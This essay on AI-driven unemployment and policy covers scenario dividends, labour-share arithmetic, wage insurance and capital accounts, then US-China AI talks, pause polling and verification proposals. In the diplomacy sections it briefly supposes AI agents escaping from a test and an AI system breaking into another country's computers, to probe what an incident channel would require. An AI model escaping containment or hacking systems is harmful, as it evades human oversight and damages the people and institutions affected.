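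Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents running around the clock at 20 times human speed. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so after adjusting for speed, these agents would match the working hours of about five billion office workers, which is more than the number of people employed worldwide.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a similar result in theory. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that is essential for output to keep growing. People may keep other work, but their wages end up equal to the cost of the computing that could do it instead. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, even if wages do not.

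For example, suppose people's work stays worth $10 trillion a year, while AI's output starts at $10 trillion and doubles every year. Labour's share of total output falls from 50% to 3% after five years and 0.1% after ten. Nobody has taken a pay cut, but by then a general strike would reduce the economy's output by only 0.1%, compared with half at the start.

### The cap and the dividend

The governments in the scenario worry that growth this fast would be destabilising. They confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year, which limits the economy to doubling about once a year.

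Governments enforce the limit with a cap-and-trade system. Each government issues a fixed number of permits, which companies need for their robots and compute and can sell if they don't use them. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

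Permits have a price because the cap keeps robots scarce. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and run and would earn its owner $250,000 over its life. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots until competition pushed those earnings down to about $50,000. With a cap, the earnings stay high, so companies will pay up to $200,000 for a permit, and the government collects the profit. This fits the rest of the plan, under which many AI companies would compete and otherwise have little profit to tax.

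In the scenario, the American government distributes most of the fees among all adults as a citizens' dividend. Benzinga reports the dividend as $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. *Introducing Plan A* has $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are hard to compare with a salary today. Most goods become so cheap that the scenario ties the dividend to compute production and adjusts the dollar amounts for falling prices.

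The 2032 figures roughly add up. Permits for 80 million robots would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. The later figures are harder to reconcile, because the dividend grows 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while an economy that doubles every year grows only eightfold in that time. The government would therefore have to pay out nearly three times as large a share of national income.

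The cap does little to protect jobs. A robot that works 120 hours a week replaces three people, so 80 million robots could do the work of 240 million people, which is more than the American labour force of about 170 million. If a permit lasted five years, it would add about $6.40 to the cost of each hour of robot work. To add $20, the permit would have to cost more than $600,000. A government that wanted to keep people in work would need a much lower cap and would have to accept slower growth.

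The LessWrong reviewer expects Democrats and Republicans to fight over the caps, with Democrats wanting strict ones to protect jobs and Republicans wanting high ones to create wealth. The reviewer also thinks a cap in 2032 may come slightly late, because a large shock to employment would probably arrive around 2031 without regulation.

### What people keep and lose

Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable, with new homes built by robots and goods that cost almost nothing. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold over the 2030s. A few jobs, such as making things by hand, survive because customers want a person to do them. Kokotajlo is less sure about everything else, but he expects the social changes to be "very bewildering and scary", with today's political factions destroyed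 and rebuilt around new disputes.

Kokotajlo also accepts that people would lose power along with their jobs and become "just mouths to feed". The plan is meant to make up for this by helping voters supervise their leaders. Voters could consult AI forecasts of what a policy was likely to do. Companies would invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters would press candidates to answer questions while connected to one. Kokotajlo admits that leaders could instead use lie detectors to purge possible whistleblowers while refusing to take the test themselves. The LessWrong reviewer sees about a 70% chance that lie detection becomes reliable in time.

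People outside the United States have less protection. Under the plan, the United States also pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults abroad, excluding China, which has its own AI boom. The average rises to $10,000 by 2035, a hundredth of what an American gets. Foreigners can't vote against an American president who cuts the payments. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* points out that the United States is the country that can tax the main AI companies or take stakes in them, and calls the politics of American foreign aid "unbelievably bleak".

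### If AI stopped improving today

A halt would keep people in work for longer, though it wouldn't protect every job. Kokotajlo guesses that existing models would change the world about as much as the internet did. He bases this on businesses having built little with them so far. The internet destroyed some occupations and created others, but employers still needed most people.

Restrepo's theory gives some reason to expect the same here, because in it labour's share falls to zero only if AI can eventually do all the bottleneck work. If a halt left some of that work beyond AI, employers would still need people to do it, and might pay them more as AI made other work cheaper. With AI's abilities fixed, a student could also see what it does badly and train for that, whereas under the AI 2040 slowdown the skill might be worthless by graduation.

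Other people would lose their jobs to AI that already exists. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* estimates that about 20 million Americans work in the office, administrative and business jobs that Goldman Sachs considers most exposed to automation. Electricians and construction managers are in demand now because companies are building data centres, so some of them would also lose work if a halt discouraged construction.

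A halt would also produce less wealth to share. The LessWrong reviewer suspects this would make Plan S less politically stable than Plan A, because a government could not offer voters a $45,000 dividend in return for their patience.

Ordinary safety regulation protects jobs less than a halt would. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't limit how many workers a company may replace, and neither do the EU's rules for general-purpose models. If development continued at full speed under those rules, people would probably become unnecessary sooner than in AI 2040.

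### The job market in late 2026

American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force shrank by a million over the past year, and if all of those people were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6%.

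AI is not an obvious cause of the November job losses. Leisure and hospitality, which current AI can hardly automate, lost the most jobs (31,000), while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers are struggling with high interest rates and inflation. One economist quoted by Rainey was delighted with the jobs report because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

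Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are not a reliable guide either. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It can also use AI instead of replacing people who leave, which doesn't count as a layoff.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) describes AI adoption as still at an early stage, so much of the job displacement that existing AI could cause has probably not happened yet. It adds that official statistics don't track adoption or its effects on jobs quickly enough or in enough detail.

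The clearest warning sign concerns entry-level workers. In its framework, Anthropic cites two studies, one of them its own, as evidence that their employment has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. The framework gives no figure for the gap, and slower growth does not necessarily mean that jobs were lost.

None of this is strong evidence about later systems. As long as AI can do only nine-tenths of a job, an employer still needs someone for the last tenth, and that person may become far more productive and better paid. Once AI can do the last tenth too, the employer needs nobody for the job. Employment could look healthy until shortly before it collapses, or stay healthy if some of the last tenth proves very hard to automate. The figures for 2026 are consistent with both outcomes.

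### Measures that keep people in work

Anthropic's framework, published in June, matches its policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any in American history. November's rate is below all three. The rate fell that month even though the economy lost jobs, which shows a problem with using unemployment as the main trigger. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

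At the lowest level, the framework includes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one. Someone who went from $80,000 to $50,000 might get half the difference, $15,000 a year, for a few years. In an American study, wage insurance got more people back to work and paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance protects income and work only while there are jobs to take.

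Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining programmes as mixed, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. Tax credits for companies that move staff to new roles instead of dismissing them can save jobs, but they can also prop up unproductive firms and lead to fraud.

If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would want unemployment insurance extended automatically. It would also support rules and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" inside companies. Such measures would slow the use of AI, so they could protect jobs even from models that already exist, which a halt to training can't do. The rules would have to cover a whole industry, because a firm that replaced its staff more slowly than its competitors would lose customers. They would do nothing about a dangerous model in a laboratory. Anthropic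 does not explain what the rules would be, and a company that sells AI has an interest in keeping them mild.

Some of these policies, such as wage insurance and retention credits, could become a hindrance if most jobs disappear for good, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. Anthropic expects to phase some of them out in that case.

### Measures that share the profits

Capital accounts give people investments of their own. Under Anthropic's proposal, the accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns would expand to cover all working-age adults, and policymakers could fund them partly with shares in AI companies. The accounts need time to grow. A $10,000 account that grew by 7% a year would be worth about $19,700 after ten years and could pay out 4% a year, or about $790. Replacing a $60,000 salary at the same rate would require $1.5 million.

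Which shares the accounts hold also matters. In the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two members of the AI 2040 team discuss why AI stocks might do worse than a broad index. The plan's publication rules would help competitors cut into AI companies' profits. A fund that held the whole market would still gain if the benefits of AI went to other industries.

Taxes on AI pay for other measures. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital, so their revenue falls behind as income shifts from workers to owners. Anthropic lists levies on tokens, compute or AI revenue as possible replacements, along with higher capital gains and consumption taxes, but isn't ready to recommend any of them. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went somewhat further and proposed moving taxes from payrolls to capital gains, creating a national fund partly financed by AI companies, and testing a four-day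 week at full pay (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). A tax on compute also makes AI more expensive relative to people, which protects a few jobs.

A public fund that owns shares can collect dividends even from companies that move abroad. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5% stake. If the company were worth $1 trillion, that stake would come to a one-time payment of about $185 for each American adult. A fund would need to own a large part of the economy for its dividends to replace wages.

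Basic income pays everyone cash, whatever they own and whether or not they work. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed a form of it called an "AI dividend" in April (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). While there are still jobs, a basic income strengthens workers against employers because they can afford to refuse a bad job, but it gives them no leverage over the government that pays it.

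| Measure | Income | Work | Bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage insurance | Partly, for a few years | Yes, while jobs exist | Very little |
| Retraining | Only through a new job | Yes, where employers are hiring | A little, because workers can leave more easily |
| Capital accounts | Yes, if they start early or large | No | Some, if owners can vote their shares |
| Taxes on AI or compute | Only if the government pays the money out | Slightly | No, and the state relies more on AI companies |
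| Public ownership stakes | Yes, if the fund is large | No | Some, through voters' control of the fund |
| Basic income | Yes | No | Against employers, but not against the state |

### Could a government take the money back?

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare these schemes by how much control people get over the machines that earn the money. Basic income gives them the least, because all they can do is vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. A public fund adds a shareholder's powers. Personal shares add more, because the owner can vote and collect dividends without going through the state. This ranking isn't strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might control companies better than millions of small shareholders who ignored theirs.

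A basic income might depend on goodwill, because a government that no longer needs workers could slowly stop paying it. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every rich country supports many people who can't work. They explain how such support could last even if only the wealthy had power. Each wealthy person would pay taxes to avoid punishment by the others, who would punish cheats to avoid being punished themselves. But this arrangement could break down after a shock, or if the wealthy renegotiated it.

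US law protects property more strongly than benefits. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled in Flemming v. Nestor that paying into Social Security doesn't give a worker a property right to the benefits, so Congress can change them. But if the government seizes someone's shares, the Constitution requires it to compensate them. A citizens' dividend would have only the weaker protection of a benefit unless the law that created it said otherwise. Owning shares wouldn't fully protect people's income either, because a government can let them keep the shares and tax away the income.

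A constitutional right to the dividend would be harder to remove, because repealing an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But the amendment would have to protect the payment itself, preferably as a share of national output, since a fixed sum could become trivial. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 the governor roughly halved that payment, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do it.

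Courts can't protect a right against a government that ignores them and no longer needs human soldiers or officials. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen a device that can shut down particular machines, as a substitute for the power to strike. If these devices covered half the country's robots, a tenth of citizens acting together could stop 5% of all the country's robots. They acknowledge "immense risks". Hackers or a foreign army might get hold of the devices, and a government could pressure owners one at a time to give theirs up.

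People could win any of these protections more easily while they can still strike, and a pause helps human influence most by prolonging that period. In the AI 2040 scenario, mass unemployment begins in the early 2030s, so Americans would have only a few years to amend their constitution. That can be enough time. In 1971 Congress and the states took 100 days to lower the voting age to 18, because hardly anyone in power objected.

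## Would governments agree?

A pause gives people more time only if governments agree to one. By early December 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither had promised to limit the AI it builds. A few other countries had promised more.

### Three summits in seven months

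Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but the introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

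When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States reached written understandings on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

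The American text is almost the same, except that it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use this term. However, China's list uses "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general and is not a negotiation over banning superintelligence.

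Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, the White House would break no promise by deciding not to tell China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on minimum guardrails, but does not specify them. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

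A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a firmer result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first rule would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself, but the second would allow it if a person had launched the operation.

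Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the military agreement, the AI Dialogue or the incident channel. The idea is only partly new, because Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What "human control" commits China to

Xi has consistently said, including in Washington and Shenzhen, that AI must always remain under human control. In July he also called for shared rules and technical standards. His position is more cautious than Trump's, but it doesn't imply a slowdown. A government could build superintelligence as fast as possible and still claim to respect this principle, as long as its officials believed they could control the result.

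China's official accounts of the two summits that followed Amodei's September essay mention neither his proposal for a verifiable agreement nor any limit on the pace of AI development.

Even before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators and state media thought the United States wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage (Asia Times, 2026). They also expected further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Officials who think this way would probably see a call to slow down as an attempt to protect the American lead. That suspicion is reasonable because Amodei does want to preserve the lead, even if his fears about safety are sincere.

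### The United Nations and the Paris Call

In September, technology executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so most of the work would fall to his successor. The General Assembly can't impose such a framework on its members, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

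Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

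| Initiative | What it offers | What it binds anyone to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China AI Dialogue | Talks about risks and benefits | Meet and exchange views |
| US–China incident channel | A way to send urgent messages | Set up the channel, but not report any particular incident |
| Military understanding | Human involvement in some military decisions | Nothing specific, because neither side has explained how it would work |
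| Executives' appeal to the UN | Pressure on governments | Nothing |
| Guterres's call | A global framework within a year | Nothing, unless countries write one and join it |
| Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts | Keep a voluntary promise with no deadlines or common risk limits |

The Paris Call could still be useful if its signers warn each other quickly. But a company can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, and no signer has agreed to stop a model that fails a test.

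### What the public supports

Politicians who wanted a pause could cite polls. PauseAI (2024) puts American support at 64% to 69% but doesn't give the questions the polls asked. The 69% figure matches a YouGov poll from April 2023. Other polls got quite different results because they asked about different things.

| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
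| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 | After a description of the open letter from technology leaders, support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"? | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; 2,444 | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, in more neutral wording? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup | April–May 2025; 3,128 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI quickly even if that means fewer rules? | 80% prefer rules, 9% prefer speed |
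| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025; 2,000 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and if so, when? | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause and quoted their fears, but didn't mention the possible downsides of a pause or whether China would join. It also asked about a pause of only six months on only "some kinds" of AI, which is easy to accept. Rethink Priorities found 20% of people neutral, which explains part of the difference in support between the two polls. Among people who took a side, support was 84% in the YouGov poll and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll.

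Gallup's 80% figure measures support for rules that might slow AI down, not for a pause. The result from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, counts people who want proof of safety first together with people who never want superhuman AI. A politician would be wrong to read all four results as support for a halt lasting decades.

Few people in these polls wanted AI developed as fast as possible, so a government that slowed it down might face little resistance from voters. The polls are weaker evidence that voters would force a reluctant government to act. All four predate the incidents and job market of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

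### Why either country might stop

The leading country might stop because its models are likely to become dangerous first. It also has something to offer in negotiations, and an agreement that froze both countries' progress would preserve its lead. The follower would stay behind, but it would no longer have to fear the leader reaching superintelligence first and using it to dominate everyone else. It might also get access to chips or research in return for agreeing.

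PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Gan notes that cooperation is easier with few participants and a large shared stake, which favours starting with two countries. But Gan also cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because the inspections that would reassure a rival can expose military secrets.

These incentives depend heavily on how dangerous each leader thinks AI is. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. A president might instead think it is 1% whatever either country does. The table shows what an agreement would be worth to that president at the start of a pause, under Gan's other assumptions.

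| | With Gan's risks | With a 1% risk in every case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from a joint pause instead of a race | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | 32% | 70% |
| Cost of enough monitoring | 0.86 | 2.69 |

The sceptical president would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to cheat, so keeping it going would take more monitoring. That monitoring would cost more than four times what the agreement was worth. Better inspection equipment would help, but it would have to become much cheaper to make up for the president's scepticism.

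Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi is more cautious, but an agreement has to be worthwhile for both leaders. A frightening incident or a new president could change the American position fairly quickly.

Even a willing president might struggle to make an agreement last. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which means votes from both parties. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

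### Would slowing America also slow China?

If China depends on American research, the United States could slow down without waiting for an agreement. Kokotajlo expects this to work because Chinese companies build largely on American advances. In the simplified version of Gan's model, much depends on whether Kokotajlo is right.

Suppose China stays *L* months behind the United States, and a share *s* of its progress comes from American work. If the United States stopped, that contribution would shrink in proportion to the remaining gap, and China would catch up after

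*L* × −ln(1 − *s*) / *s* months.

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from American work | Catch-up time if China is 3 months behind | Catch-up time if China is 6 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 15.4 months |

Assuming a six-month lag and an 80% share, an American stop would slow Chinese progress gradually, by 55% after six months and 80% by the time China caught up.

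A slowdown could last longer than a stop. If American companies halved their pace in the same example, Chinese companies would eventually slow to half speed too and settle about 4.5 months behind. They would overtake the American companies only if their own research, without American help, was faster than the reduced American pace. But the gap in ability would be smaller than before the slowdown, so if the United States later stopped completely, China would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12.

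The type of slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some American rules could make American development safer but raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe if China kept racing. A monthly limit on risk, for example, slows American companies most late in the race, when their models are most capable and China has the best chance of catching up.

Nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from American work. Gan's figure of 81% follows from AI Futures Project's own judgements that China is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so it isn't independent evidence for Kokotajlo's claim.

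The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first on one independent index among models anyone can download. In November Alibaba claimed that its Qwen4-Max rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg. But the leading American companies have much stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead.

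China has stayed this close to the United States with worse chips. Bessent said China's efforts to build its own chips were "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in defending American export controls. The size of the gap is consistent with at least two explanations. Chinese companies may borrow a great deal from American ones, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too. Or their own researchers may be unusually efficient, in which case they would keep going.

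A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows when there is less American work to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic may create that situation if they keep more of their models internal. Kokotajlo's claim would look much stronger if Chinese companies then fell further behind. If they kept pace, a long American slowdown that China didn't join would be very risky.

Export controls on chips make an agreement harder to negotiate. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. The controls therefore give the United States more time to pause alone, but China would probably want them relaxed in return for joining a pause. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

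### A first step that both sides could check

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could start by deciding what the incident channel is for. For example, each government could promise to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory had broken into computers in the other country. The attacked country could compare the warnings it received with its own records and would sometimes catch a failure to report, but it couldn't check incidents that stayed inside the other country.

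The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1988, when they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Neither side had to give up any missiles, and each could watch for launches the other hadn't announced.

A more ambitious first step would be a joint trial of monitoring equipment. Each country would choose one small data centre and let engineers from the other install sensors there. The hosts would run a public model and secretly start training at random times, and the visitors would try to detect the training. Neither country would have to reveal its best models or hardware, because the model would be public and both could use Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences.

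This would fit Trump's opposition to global rules, since it would not limit any company. It would also show both governments how often the equipment missed training or raised a false alarm, which they need to know before relying on it. American and Soviet scientists ran a similar experiment in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not come into force until 1990.
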